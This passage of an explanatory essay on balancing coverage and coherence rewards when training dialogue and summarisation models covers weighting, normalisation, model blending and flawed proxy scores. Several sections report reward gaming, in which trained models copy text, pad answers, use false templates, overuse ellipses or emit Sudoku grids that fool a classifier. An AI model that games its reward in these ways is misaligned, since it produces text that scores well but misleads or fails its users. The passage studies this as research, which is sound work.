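| Abstracts | 0.13 to 0.79 | 0.15 | 3.81 |

In every row, each further point of coverage loses more coherence closer to the coverage-only end. The trade-off curve therefore bends outward, and maximizing a weighted sum of the two rewards can produce the combined bot. On Wikipedia, choosing between the two single-reward bots by coin toss would average about 0.60 for coverage and 0.56 for coherence, both below the combined bot's scores.

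The abstracts show why a developer might not want to push one score to its limit. Moving from the coherence-only bot to the combined one raises coverage by 0.27 and lowers coherence by 0.04. Moving from the combined bot to the coverage-only one raises coverage by another 0.13 but lowers coherence by a further 0.50, so anyone who cares at all about coherence has reason to hesitate before making that second move.

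These weights apply to the finished bots' scores over whole conversations, while the β of 0.7 applied to the rewards for single replies, which have different ranges. The table therefore doesn't test whether 0.7 was a good choice, even though 0.7 falls just outside the range for news. With only one bot between the two extremes, the shape of the rest of the front is also unknown.

The combined bot beats the baseline on both coverage and coherence for all three kinds of passage, so the baseline is not on the front. On abstracts, for example, the combined bot scores 0.597 to the baseline's 0.363 on coverage and 0.766 to 0.565 on coherence. Some of that gain may come from extra training that the baseline didn't get. Still, a bot that starts far enough inside the front can improve on both goals at once, and it has to trade one for the other only when it reaches the front. The first view therefore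 explains why the coverage-only bot is less coherent than the combined bot, but its only explanation for a bot ending up less coherent than the baseline is that the developers gave coherence no weight.

### The same bots, judged by people

The results look different when we plot the share of gaps people filled against the coherence ratings they gave. On Wikipedia, there is still no rewarded bot that beats another on both measures. The coverage-only bot has the highest share of gaps filled (45.6%), the coherence-only bot has the highest coherence rating (2.42), and the combined bot is in between on both.

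On news and abstracts, people filled more gaps after talking to the combined bot than after talking to the coherence-only bot, and they also found the combined bot more coherent. No balance between these two goals would therefore favor the coherence-only bot. Adding readability as a third goal would not change this, since people also found the coherence-only bot harder to read.

For users who care mostly about coherence, the coherence-only bot was the wrong choice on two of the three kinds of passage, according to the people who used it. A developer who looked only at the automatic scores would have thought it a reasonable choice.

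On news and abstracts, the remaining choice is between the combined bot and the coverage-only bot, and the combined bot has the larger lead relative to the standard error. It leads by 0.43 in coherence on both kinds of passage, which is more than two standard errors by the rough estimate used earlier. The coverage-only bot leads by about six percentage points in gaps filled, or nine or ten gaps out of 160, which is close to one standard error. The human data are consistent with a real conflict between the goals, but on these passages they don't prove one. A larger study might find that the combined bot conveys just as much as the coverage-only bot.

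### Why a weight of 0.7 may not mean 70%

A weight multiplies a reward, so its effect depends on how much that reward varies between replies. If every candidate reply had the same coverage, a coverage weight of 0.99 would not affect which reply training favours.

Four replies to the question about what the lamp burned have coverage rewards with a standard deviation of 0.13. Their coherence scores, invented for this example, have a standard deviation of 0.32. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reduce these to 0.090 and 0.096, so the nominal 70:30 split gives coverage slightly less than half the effective weight.

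One remedy is to normalise each reward separately before applying the weights, by subtracting its average over the group of replies and dividing by its standard deviation. The last two columns of the table give the weighted sum without and with this step.

| Reply | Coverage reward | Coherence | Weighted sum, raw | Weighted sum, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keepers burned whale oil. | 0.184 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
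| A storm destroyed the tower in 1938. | 0.326 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 1902 until oil whale lamp storm tower destroyed. | 0.362 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| The Marden lighthouse opened in 1871. | 0.038 | 0.2 | 0.09 | −1.18 |

After normalising, a weight of 0.7 on coverage puts most of the emphasis there, and the scrambled reply wins. The reply that answers the user wins only if the weight is below about 0.64. Normalising makes the weights easier to interpret, but a developer who copied the 0.7 from an experiment run without normalising would get a very different bot.

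GRPO, a group-training method that compares each reply with its group's average, normally adds the rewards before normalising the total. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, warns that the most variable reward can then dominate regardless of the intended weights. *BalCapRL* (2026), on image captioning, proves that adding first also discards information, because replies with the same total get the same training signal even if they earned it from different rewards.

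*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the loss. Two replies each face two pass-or-fail tests, and the first reply fails both. If the second passes one, the totals are 0 and 1, which normalise to −0.71 and +0.71. If the second passes both, the totals are 0 and 2, but they normalise to the same values because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. GDPO normalises each test's results separately and then adds them, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second. A final normalisation over the whole training batch stops the numbers from growing as developers add more rewards.

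Liu and colleagues compared GDPO and GRPO on a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that was learning to call software tools. One reward was for making the right call and the other for using the right format. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, while GRPO averaged 30.2% and 76.3%. They also tried a simpler fix that keeps 1 and 2 apart, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, but the model never learned the format and scored 0% on it.

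Normalising the rewards separately did not solve everything. In another experiment, one reward was for answering a mathematics problem correctly and the other for staying under a length limit. The length limit was much easier to learn, and a smaller model earned nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy dipped. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Liu and colleagues cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but the share of overlong answers hardly changed under either method. It rose clearly only when the weight was 0.25.

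A conditional reward, which favored a short answer only if it was also correct, worked better. On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, accuracy with GDPO rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its answers were too long, so the conditional reward improved both measures relative to that model.

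A teacher bot's training could use the same idea by counting coverage only when the coherence classifier gives the reply at least, say, 0.5. In the table above, only the whale oil reply would then earn any coverage reward. Liu and colleagues tested tool use, mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer reliably. A coherence classifier makes many more mistakes than such a program, and all the coverage training would depend on it. Someone would also have to choose the threshold, which is another way of choosing the balance.

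### From hand-set weights to adjustable models

Developers of dialogue models were choosing weights by hand well before the teacher bot. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, wanted to stop chatbots from falling into loops such as "I don't know what you are talking about". They had two copies of a model talk to each other and combined three rewards:

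- 0.25 for replies that are easy to answer, meaning replies unlikely to provoke one of eight dull responses on a list
- 0.25 for new information, which penalised a turn for resembling the same speaker's previous turn
- 0.5 for coherence, based on how well the reply could be predicted from the conversation and the preceding turn from the reply

The coherence reward was added because the other two could give high scores to ungrammatical or irrelevant replies. The three rewards are built from logarithms of quite different quantities, so their weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 are a poor guide to how much each one influenced training.

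Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, measured what happens when the weights on different rewards change. T5-large wrote answers of several sentences to ambiguous questions, using passages that contained the information. People marked the errors in sample answers, and the researchers used these labels to train separate reward models for relevance (which included repetition and incoherence), factual accuracy and completeness. They then varied the weight on relevance while keeping the weights on accuracy and completeness at 0.5 and 0.3.

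| Weight on relevance | Relevance | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.637 | 0.760 | −0.231 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.513 | 0.816 | 0.139 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.425 | 0.860 | 0.241 | 110 |

Relevance and accuracy are the shares of text in which the reward models detected no error, and completeness is a score with no natural unit. None of the three versions matches or beats another on all three measures, and the answers get longer as relevance is given less weight. This is what we would expect if the goals compete. The same conflict appeared during training, when relevance rose for about 250 steps and then fell, while completeness fell and then rose.

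Removing a reward altogether had effects much like those in the teacher-bot experiment. Without the relevance reward, average length rose from 102 to 179 and the model copied large parts of the passages. Without the accuracy reward, it answered the question directly, ignored the passages and made things up. The copying is evidence for the first view because it happened even though the completeness reward came from a model trained on human judgements, not from ROUGE.

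The starting model was again inside the front. Training with the middle set of weights raised accuracy from 0.749 to 0.816 and completeness from −0.053 to 0.139, and left relevance unchanged at 0.513. Wu and colleagues also trained a version on people's overall preferences between answers. When people compared the two trained models, they preferred the one trained with separate rewards in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on overall preferences in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

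Each new set of weights means another training run, which is expensive. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a cheaper way. They train one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the parameters:

θ = λθ₁ + (1 − λ)θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two trained models, and λ can take any value from 0 to 1 without further training. Rame and colleagues hypothesised that the blended model would score at least the average of the two models' scores on every reward, which is what choosing between them by coin toss would give. Their experiments mostly supported this. Blending works because fine-tuning from a shared starting point leaves the models' parameters close together. Models trained from scratch do not blend this way.

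They tested the method on summaries by LLaMA-7b, a language model from Meta, with one reward for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They scored each front by the area between it and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, the blended models scored 0.367 and a series of separately trained weighted-sum models scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The blends did about as well and needed only two training runs instead of many. The coverage-only and coherence-only teacher bots would be candidates for blending, since both started from the baseline.

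In image generation, Rame and colleagues found that adding a small share of a second model improved the first model's score on its own reward. The combined teacher bot's lead in coherence on news and abstracts may be a similar case.

More recent work trains a single model that takes the weights as an input. For each training prompt, a program typically draws new weights, gives them to the model and uses them to score its replies. A user can then set the balance at the start of a conversation or change it halfway through. *One Model for All* (2026) develops a language model of this kind, on the grounds that one balance chosen by developers can't suit every user. It also notes that methods for tracing a complete front need too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

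An adjustable model still needs a way to combine the rewards, and *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists the same options for it as for ordinary models, from fixed weights and the Tchebycheff method to GDPO. If the method is a weighted sum, the adjustable model can miss the same non-convex parts of the Pareto front.

Adjusting the weights may also change the selected model unevenly. On the abstracts, any coverage weight from 0.13 to 0.79 selects the same teacher bot, and a slightly higher weight selects a bot with about a third of that bot's coherence. With many more models, the jumps would be smaller, but equal steps in the weights need not produce equal steps along the front. *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to spread the resulting models evenly.

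Some methods avoid weights by looking for changes that improve every goal at once. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) makes this computationally practical for large models. Its method stops at a point where no small change would improve all the goals. Many points meet this condition, however, and according to *SURF*, methods that work from each goal's gradient typically return only one per run, with no guarantee that it suits anyone's preferences.

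Hayes and colleagues object to leaving the choice of balance to engineers. An engineer who sets the weights in advance is guessing both what users want and how training will respond, since doubling a weight need not double the result. They recommend training a range of models and letting the people affected choose among them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* similarly argues that people find it easier to choose between actual alternatives than to put numbers on hypothetical trade-offs. For a teacher bot, this would mean letting learners try several versions. Their preferences might change during the day, since a person who wants a quick overview in the morning may have detailed questions in the afternoon.

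### When the scores are only proxies

All of this assumes the axes measure the right things. A front between two proxies may not be a front between the qualities they stand for, as human ratings of the coherence-only bot showed.

The relevance scores of Wu and colleagues have a similar weakness. Their relevance model matched human labels on about 70% of text segments. In all 20 of the mistakes the researchers examined, the model had labeled background information irrelevant when people found it relevant, or the reverse. Background information makes an answer more complete but possibly less relevant, so the scores are least reliable where the trade-off happens. Human ratings might show a milder or sharper conflict than the table does.

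Rame and colleagues make a related point about the word "available" in the definition of the front. The true front of a language model is unknown, because a better starting model or better data might improve every score at once. Coverage and coherence did conflict under those two scores in four bots built on one small model, but this doesn't show that they must conflict.

Adding more scores does not always remove a bad reply from the front. In the lighthouse example, the scrambled reply has the highest coverage reward of the four, so none of the others dominates it and it belongs on the front. If the developer added a perfect measure of readability as a third goal, the scrambled reply would stay there because its coverage reward would still be the highest, and the developer could remove it only by using a different coverage score.

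## Second view: the coverage score is at fault

On the second view, much of the damage arises because the coverage score does not accurately measure coverage, as the first view assumes it does. A score that counts shared words rewards a bot for copying, writing more and mentioning the right names, whether or not the user learns anything. All of these take up space that the bot could have used to answer the user, and some make its sentences worse. A better score would not reward them, so training on it should do less damage.

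Researchers can test this view by changing the coverage score and keeping the rest of the training the same. The losses in coherence should shrink if the score caused them, but would change little if they came only from competing goals.

### Four ways to exploit a coverage score

The simplest way to raise the coverage score is to copy the passage. Suppose the lighthouse bot tells the user, "A gale knocked the lighthouse down in 1938." This conveys the same fact as the last sentence of the passage, but "gale", "knocked" and "down" don't occur in the passage. Repeating "lighthouse" adds nothing to the score, because the passage contains the word only once and the bot's opening sentence has already used it. The coverage reward is 0.127, less than half the 0.326 for copying the sentence about the storm.

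A bot can also write more. ROUGE-1 F1 includes precision, which should discourage padding, but the deterrent is weak. If m words match, the bot has written n words and the passage has N, then

F1 = 2m / (n + N)

Adding a word raises the expected score whenever the word's chance of matching is more than half the current F1, or m / (n + N). After the lighthouse bot's opening sentence, F1 is 0.462, so any word with more than a 23% chance of matching is worth adding. Common words like "the" and "in" often exceed that threshold.

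A model can raise its question-answering overlap with a different trick, listing names and dates. "Marden, 1871, 1902, 1938" contains the answers to all four questions about the lighthouse passage. As Eyal and colleagues rightly said, a list gives the question-answering system more wrong candidates to choose from. But this list has only one place name, and a system that picked at random among the three dates would answer one of the three date questions correctly on average. The list would score about 0.5, the same as the opening sentence and the whale oil reply together.

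Finally, a question can't test what a reply conveys if the question-answering system can answer it without reading the reply, and newer systems can answer more questions this way. *Hi-Q* (2026), a method for answering questions that combine several facts, gave two models such questions with no source text. GPT-4o-mini got 13.1% exactly right and the stronger GPT-5 got 25.0%. *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long documents, first had three models try all 1,604 questions without the documents, then removed 190 that more than one model could answer.

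### Changing the score in a summarising system

Cai and colleagues used question-answering scores from Scialom and colleagues, who also trained a news summariser on those scores. The Scialom study is therefore a partial test of the second view.

They began by checking how well each score tracked human opinion. Three versions of a system from Paulus and colleagues had summarized 100 news articles, and people had already rated the summaries from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance. Relevance meant how well a summary captured the important parts of the article, and it is the closest thing in the study to coverage.

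| Score | Correlation with readability | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Question-answering F1 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Question-answering confidence | 0.33 | 0.31 |

All of these are low. Question-answering F1 is hardly better than ROUGE, and only confidence, the probability that the system gives to the right answer, stands out.

Scialom and colleagues then looked for the combination of scores that best predicted the human ratings. As their target they took the geometric mean of readability and relevance (the square root of their product), which is low if either one is low. The best combination was

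reward = 0.86 × ROUGE-L + 2.27 × confidence + 0.64 × question-answering F1

Three English speakers rated how several copies of one summariser, each trained on a different reward, summarised 50 new articles.

| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| No reward (baseline) | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L only | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| All three scores, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| All three scores, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |
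| Fitted weights, with extra practice on the test articles | 6.89 | 6.80 |
| Human-written summaries | 7.27 | 7.40 |

Training a model on ROUGE-L alone raised its ROUGE-L score from 37.4 to 41.6, but its summaries became close to unreadable, often beginning sensibly and then drifting into nonsense. Its ROUGE-1 score also rose, from 42.2 to 45.6, while its ROUGE-2 score fell from 17.8 to 16.3. The model was producing more of the right words but fewer of the right word pairs, as in the scrambled lighthouse reply.

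The coverage-only teacher bot had not done this. Its ROUGE-2 stayed close to its ROUGE-1, and people found it easy to read. The difference is probably that the teacher bot could see the passage it was scored against, so it could copy whole sentences. The summariser's ROUGE score compared its output with a human-written summary it never saw, so it could only guess which words would appear there.

With the fitted weights, relevance rose by 0.39 and readability did not differ significantly from the baseline, as the second view predicts. The extra practice, which used the test articles without their human summaries, raised relevance further. The summaries weren't needed because a program can make questions from any article.

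The comparison with the ROUGE-only model may not be fair, however. Like Cai and colleagues, Scialom and colleagues mixed supervised training with reinforcement learning, and γ is the share of reinforcement learning. They set γ to 0.5 for the runs with question-answering scores but gave no value for the ROUGE run. That run followed the approach of Paulus and colleagues, who had used 0.9984. If the ROUGE run also used 0.9984, it had very little supervised training to keep its language intact, and the score may not be the main reason for the collapse. The mixture does affect the results, since Scialom and colleagues got worse results with 0.9984 than with 0.5 when they used their own scores.

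Comparing the equal weights with the fitted ones avoids this problem, since γ was 0.5 in both runs. The fitted weights cut ROUGE-L's share of the total weight from 33% to 23%. Readability was a full point higher with the fitted weights, and the difference in relevance was not significant. This result is better evidence for the second view, but it has another explanation. Confidence tracked readability better than the other scores did, and the fitted weights more than doubled the weight on confidence. The reward may have worked because it favored readable prose as well as coverage, which is the kind of balancing recommended under the first view.

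### The Summary Loop and its patches

Laban, Hsi and colleagues (2021), in *The Summary Loop*, did without ROUGE and human summaries altogether. They trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to summarise news with a gap-filling score:

1. A program picks the 15 most distinctive words in the article, meaning words that are frequent there and rare elsewhere, and blanks out every occurrence.
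2. A second model reads the summary and the article with its gaps, and fills them in.
3. The raw coverage score is the share of gaps it fills correctly.

The second model can see the rest of the article, so it can often guess. If "Chile" is visible and the gap is next to the word "capital", "Santiago" is a good bet. With no summary at all, the model filled 33.4% of the gaps. Laban and colleagues therefore subtracted what it could guess:

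coverage = share filled with the summary − share filled with no summary

By this measure, human-written summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail score 0.392 instead of 0.726.

The correction makes the score easier to interpret, but it has no effect on training. Laban and colleagues used the self-critical method, which compares two summaries of the same article. The correction subtracts the same number from both scores, so the difference between them stays the same: (a − c) − (b − c) = a − b. Guessable gaps don't favour one summary over another, but they leave fewer gaps that distinguish good summaries from bad ones.

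The gap-filling score rewards copying less than ROUGE does. The human-written summaries averaged about 46 words, and copying the first 46 words of the article scored only 0.315. This advantage did not hold on a second collection, with summaries of about 24 words, where the copied openings scored slightly higher than the human summaries (0.203 against 0.191).

The coverage score favours longer summaries. Across the summaries that Laban and colleagues tested, the correlation between length and raw coverage was 0.56. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a longer summary has room for more information. To stop the model from simply writing more, Laban and colleagues trained separate versions with fixed limits of about 10, 24 and 46 words.

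Coverage alone also does not reward grammatical English, since words like "the" are never among the gaps. Laban and colleagues added a fluency score from a language model, making the reward 5 × coverage + fluency. The summariser still learned shortcuts. In one case it wrote every summary in the form "X talks with Y about the Z", filling the slots with names and keywords from the article. These sentences were fluent and helped to fill a few gaps, but they were often false, because the people in the article had not necessarily talked to each other.

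In response, they added three penalties:

- for repeating any sequence of three words
- for failing to produce the marker that ends a summary, which usually meant that the last sentence was incomplete
- for using a template, which a program detected by checking the last 100 summaries for any word that appeared at the same position in more than half of them

The third rule catches "talks" as the second word and "about" as the fifth. Each penalty took 2 points off the reward, roughly three-quarters of the finished 46-word model's average of about 2.6. Between 2% and 5% of the finished models' summaries still broke each rule. A less regular template could avoid the third rule altogether. For example, if the model sometimes gave a person's full name and sometimes only a surname, "talks" would move between positions.

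The resulting summariser copied less. It mostly copied from the article for the first two days of a ten-day training run, then learned to compress and merge sentences. Its copied stretches averaged 7.8 words, compared with 14.8 and 25.2 in two earlier systems that had learned from human summaries, and 4.2 in the human summaries themselves. But it also made more mistakes than the system that copied most. One of the researchers checked 200 summaries from each system without knowing which had written them, and found inaccuracies in 24% of the new system's summaries and grammatical errors in 18%, compared with 11% and 7% for the system that copied most. Among the teacher bots, too, the one that reworded its source also misrepresented it. When a model copies less, the quality of its summaries depends more on its own ability to write and reason.

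### Why a score that tests well can fail in training

Many newer scores are models trained on human labels to predict what people would think of a text, and their faults are harder to see than ROUGE's, which are visible in its formula. *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways such a score can come to reward bad text.

The first is labelling error. If annotators carelessly mark every long paragraph as persuasive, the score will favour long paragraphs, including nonsensical ones.

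The second is an accidental pattern in labels that are otherwise correct. In one collection of translations, experts had marked 98.3% of ellipses ("...") as free of error. A translation model trained on a score learned from those labels put an ellipsis in more than three-quarters of its output. In other runs it overused the word "conduct", and wrote of countries that "conduct the evidence". Pang and colleagues suspect that banning one such word would only lead the model to overuse another.

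The third is a lack of relevant examples. The training data for a classifier of whether summaries were faithful to their articles included no summaries shorter than seven tokens (words or pieces of words). Over 90% of the summaries from a model trained against this classifier were one or two tokens long.

Pang and colleagues used Sudoku, where a program can check every answer, to measure the effect of labelling errors. A model received the first part of a completed grid and had to supply the rest. The score came from a classifier trained on a million grids, half labelled valid and half labelled invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 were invalid. These 500 were the only grids in the collection that ended in 7.

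The classifier was right on 99.3% of held-back test grids. But when Pang and colleagues gave it 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7, it accepted all of them. A model trained only to imitate the grids labelled valid completed 74.7% of puzzles correctly. A model trained by reinforcement learning against the classifier earned an average reward above 0.8, but about 85% of its grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid.

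One wrong label in every 2,000 was enough to cause the flaw. Very few test grids triggered it, because they came from the same collection as the training grids. But once the model came across a grid ending in 7, the high reward led it to produce more and more of them.

The data for the teacher bots' coherence classifier had some wrong labels and no examples of garbled text. Its accuracy on human sentences is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave on a bot's output after thousands of training steps.

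One remedy is to repeatedly collect human labels on the model's latest outputs and retrain the score on them, so that the score soon penalises each new trick the model learns. Pang and colleagues say this has worked well so far, but only where developers could get enough good labels over enough rounds.

### Better questions

According to the 2025 survey *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, a question-answering score depends on good questions and a system that can answer them. Large language models have improved both.

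In *LongSumEval*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write six to twelve questions about a document, including "how" and "why" questions, and rank them by importance. The model must then answer each one from the summary, or reply "unanswerable" if the answer isn't there. Coverage is the share of questions it can answer. This corrects two of the older score's faults, since questions no longer have to be about names and dates, and the model no longer has to guess.

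Agreement with human coverage ratings improved on some collections but not others. On patents, using the stronger of two language models gave a rank correlation of 0.74 with the human ratings, compared with 0.53 for SummaQA, the software version of the scores by Scialom and colleagues. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.22 on Reddit posts, and both were 0.50 on one collection of news summaries.

The new score also has a loophole, because it counts every question that the summary answers, even if the answer is wrong. "A storm destroyed the tower in 1950" would earn full credit for the date even if the storm happened in another year. Nguyen and colleagues catch such errors with a second score, which measures factual consistency by using the original document to answer questions about the summary's claims.

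They also used the scores to improve summaries without training, by showing a language model the unanswered questions and asking it to revise. On patents, coverage rose from 0.55 to 0.77 and consistency from 0.82 to 0.88. On scientific papers, coverage rose from 0.53 to 0.59 but consistency fell from 0.78 to 0.73. The trade-off therefore remained only for scientific papers, at least as judged by the same scores that guided the revisions.

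### Charging for padding

Another fix keeps the coverage score and adds a penalty for everything else the model writes. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Eat Your Precision* by training a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer medical questions. Each question came with a checklist of points a good answer should include. The usual reward is the weighted share of the checklist that the answer covers, which they call recall.

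They added a measure of precision, the share of the answer's sentences that are both correct and necessary. To judge necessity, a language model matches sentences to points on the checklist. Each point carries one unit of credit, split equally among all the sentences that address it, so saying the same thing four times leaves each sentence with a quarter of the credit. Sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. The reward combines precision P and recall R in the same way that ROUGE's F1 does, with a setting β that gives recall more weight when it is above 1:

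reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

| Training | Recall | Precision | Average length | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – |
| Coverage only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% |
| Coverage and precision, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% |

With coverage as the only reward, the model covered far more of the checklist, but its answers became nearly four times as long and almost always lost to the original model's in direct comparison. Adding precision to the reward reversed this while keeping most of the gain in coverage. With β at 1.25, recall was 35.8, as high as with the coverage-only reward, and precision was 49.0, higher than the original model's.

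This strongly supports the second view, because covering the checklist and avoiding waste can hardly be in real conflict if a different reward let the model do both. But on ResearchQA, a set of science questions from outside the training data, recall was lower with the combined reward (58.9) than with coverage alone (64.4). Language models also did all the judging, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the shorter answers.

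How Ryu and colleagues combined the two measures mattered. With a simple average, recall dropped to 26.2, because the model could make up for poor coverage with high precision. Adding two lines to the checklist that asked for necessary and correct answers did very little. The model trained that way beat the original in only 4.3% of comparisons.

*SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a gap-filling score with a similar penalty. Its summariser condenses the record of an AI agent's earlier work so that the agent doesn't have to reread all of it. During training, a program hides about half of the old record, and a second model tries to rebuild the missing parts from the summary. A third model grades the reconstruction on how much it recovers and how much of it is true, so wild guessing lowers the grade. The reward is this grade minus a penalty for the summary's length.

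On a web research benchmark, an agent using these summaries scored 0.48, against 0.52 with the full record. The score fell to 0.41 when Zhang and colleagues replaced the gap-filling reward, which tests what a reader can recover from the summary, with a language model's direct opinion of the summary. However, the readers were all AI systems, and a terse list of facts might work well for an agent but badly for a person.

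### Attacks on the repaired scores

Other recent work is less encouraging about question-answering scores. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, ran simple tests on SummaQA. When they added up to five sentences from unrelated documents to a summary, the score did not fall. When they built a summary from scratch, one sentence at a time, the score did not rise. The score also stayed steady when a language model made summaries longer or shorter without changing their content. This would normally be a strength, but it may only mean that the score barely changes, since it also stayed steady when the content changed.

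In a second experiment, 20 volunteers asked about topics from their own work and chose between competing summaries of research papers. SummaQA's agreement with their choices was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That was the highest agreement of any score in the study, including several that used a language model as the judge.

Confidence, the score that contributed most to the reward that Scialom and colleagues fitted, may also be risky to train on. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to summarise information about a user from several sources. One of its rewards was the probability that another model, given the summary, assigned to the correct label, and this was particularly easy to exploit. The summaries concentrated on the user's activities, which affected the probability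 most, and took little from the other sources. A teacher bot trained on confidence might likewise dwell on whatever made the answers most certain and leave out the rest.

A score can agree closely with human ratings and still have such problems. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. A language model acting as judge agreed best with human ratings, but it was vulnerable to changes that added no information. The tests included appending empty sentences and rewriting the text in another style.

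### How much a better score could fix

The standard reply to the second view is that every repaired score has further gaps. The evidence so far mostly supports this. The Summary Loop needed a fluency score, then a length limit, then three penalties. *LongSumEval* stopped the guessing but gave credit for wrong answers. Pang and colleagues also cite a mathematical result that, unless a proxy is trivially related to true quality, there is some pair of possible models in which the one with the higher proxy score is worse.

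However, that result covers all possible models, and training reaches only some of them. A gap does harm only if training reaches it and the damage is large. In the medical experiment, the model trained on coverage alone nearly always lost to the original, but the model trained on the repaired reward usually beat it, even though that reward surely still had gaps. A better score can therefore help a developer a lot even if it isn't perfect.

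Xu and colleagues suggest a more principled way to close the gaps, which is to estimate mutual information, the amount that knowing one text tells you about another. If X is a reply, Y is a reference text and σ is any way of rewriting the reply without looking at the reference, then

I(σ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Rewriting can't add information about a text the writer hasn't seen. If the score measured mutual information exactly, padding and changes of style wouldn't raise it. Real scores only estimate mutual information, although the best ones Xu and colleagues built were much harder to manipulate than a language model acting as judge. The guarantee also doesn't apply to a teacher bot whose reference is the passage itself, because the bot can see the passage, and no reply shares more information with it than a complete copy.

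Copying points to a limit that no coverage score can remove. In the lighthouse conversation, question-answering overlap scored the storm reply above the whale oil reply because none of its four questions was about the oil. Suppose a better program adds the question "What did the lamp burn?" Either reply, together with the opening sentence, now scores 0.6. The copied sentence "Its lamp burned whale oil until 1902" would instead bring the total to 0.8, and it answers the user. Better questions have removed the penalty for being responsive, and even a small reward for coherence would now put the whale oil reply ahead of the storm reply.

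But the score still compares the bot's words only with the passage. If the user had asked when the lighthouse was painted, the reply about the storm would get the same score. A reply that explained what whale oil is would still answer none of the questions about the passage, however good those questions are.

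## Third view: training pulls the model away from fluent language

The third view is that reward training causes much of the loss in coherence, whatever score it uses. A language model writes grammatical sentences because it has learned from a lot of human text which words tend to follow which. Reward training changes the weights that hold this knowledge, and a coverage score does not reward preserving it. Only a tiny fraction of possible word sequences are readable English, so a large enough change to the weights, in almost any direction, will probably make the model's output harder to read.

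If so, a developer with only a crude score could still get good results by keeping the model close to ordinary language during training.

### The same reward, with and without human summaries

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) started with a small network trained to summarise news on 287,113 articles with human-written summaries. From it they trained two more versions with the self-critical method, using ROUGE-L as the reward. The only difference was that one version trained on the reward alone, while the other also continued training on the human summaries. Five people rated each version's summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10.

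| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only version had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and was by far the hardest to read. Its summaries tended to end in fragments. A summary about the racing driver Jenson Button opened with clean sentences from the article and ended "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And. ." It scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the mixed version's summary of the same article scored 44.0. Stray words like "in" and "and" match often enough to raise the expected score.

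Adding training on human summaries raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04, although the reward was as crude as before. This is the best evidence for the third view, because it suggests that a faulty score did not have to ruin the language. Someone who holds the first view could answer that the human summaries were a second goal, and that the mixed version gave up almost half of the gain in ROUGE-1 to meet it. But readers also found the mixed summaries more relevant, so the lower ROUGE score did not make the summaries worse for them. On a second collection, from the New York Times, the mixed version kept nearly all of the gain (47.03, against 47.22 for reward only and 44.26 for supervised only).

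Paulus and colleagues set γ, the share of reinforcement learning, to 0.9984, which left only 0.0016 for supervised training on the human summaries. However, the reinforcement part multiplies each word's log-probability by the difference in ROUGE between two summaries. That difference may be only a few hundredths, and it can be positive or negative, so many of these pushes cancel out. The supervised part always pushes towards the human wording, and over thousands of steps a small push can add up. Even if Scialom and colleagues also used a γ of 0.9984 for the ROUGE run that produced near-unreadable summaries, that value is less likely to be the explanation, because the language stayed intact here with the same γ.

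### Two restraints

The supervised restraint asks the model to predict a human text word by word. If w*₁, w*₂ and so on are the words of the human summary, the loss is

L(supervised) = −Σ log p(w*ₜ | w*₁ … w*ₜ₋₁, article)

Paulus and colleagues combined this with the reinforcement loss by the same formula that Cai and colleagues later used for the teacher bots.

The other common restraint is a KL penalty, which needs no human text during reward training. With it, training maximises

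average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ original model)

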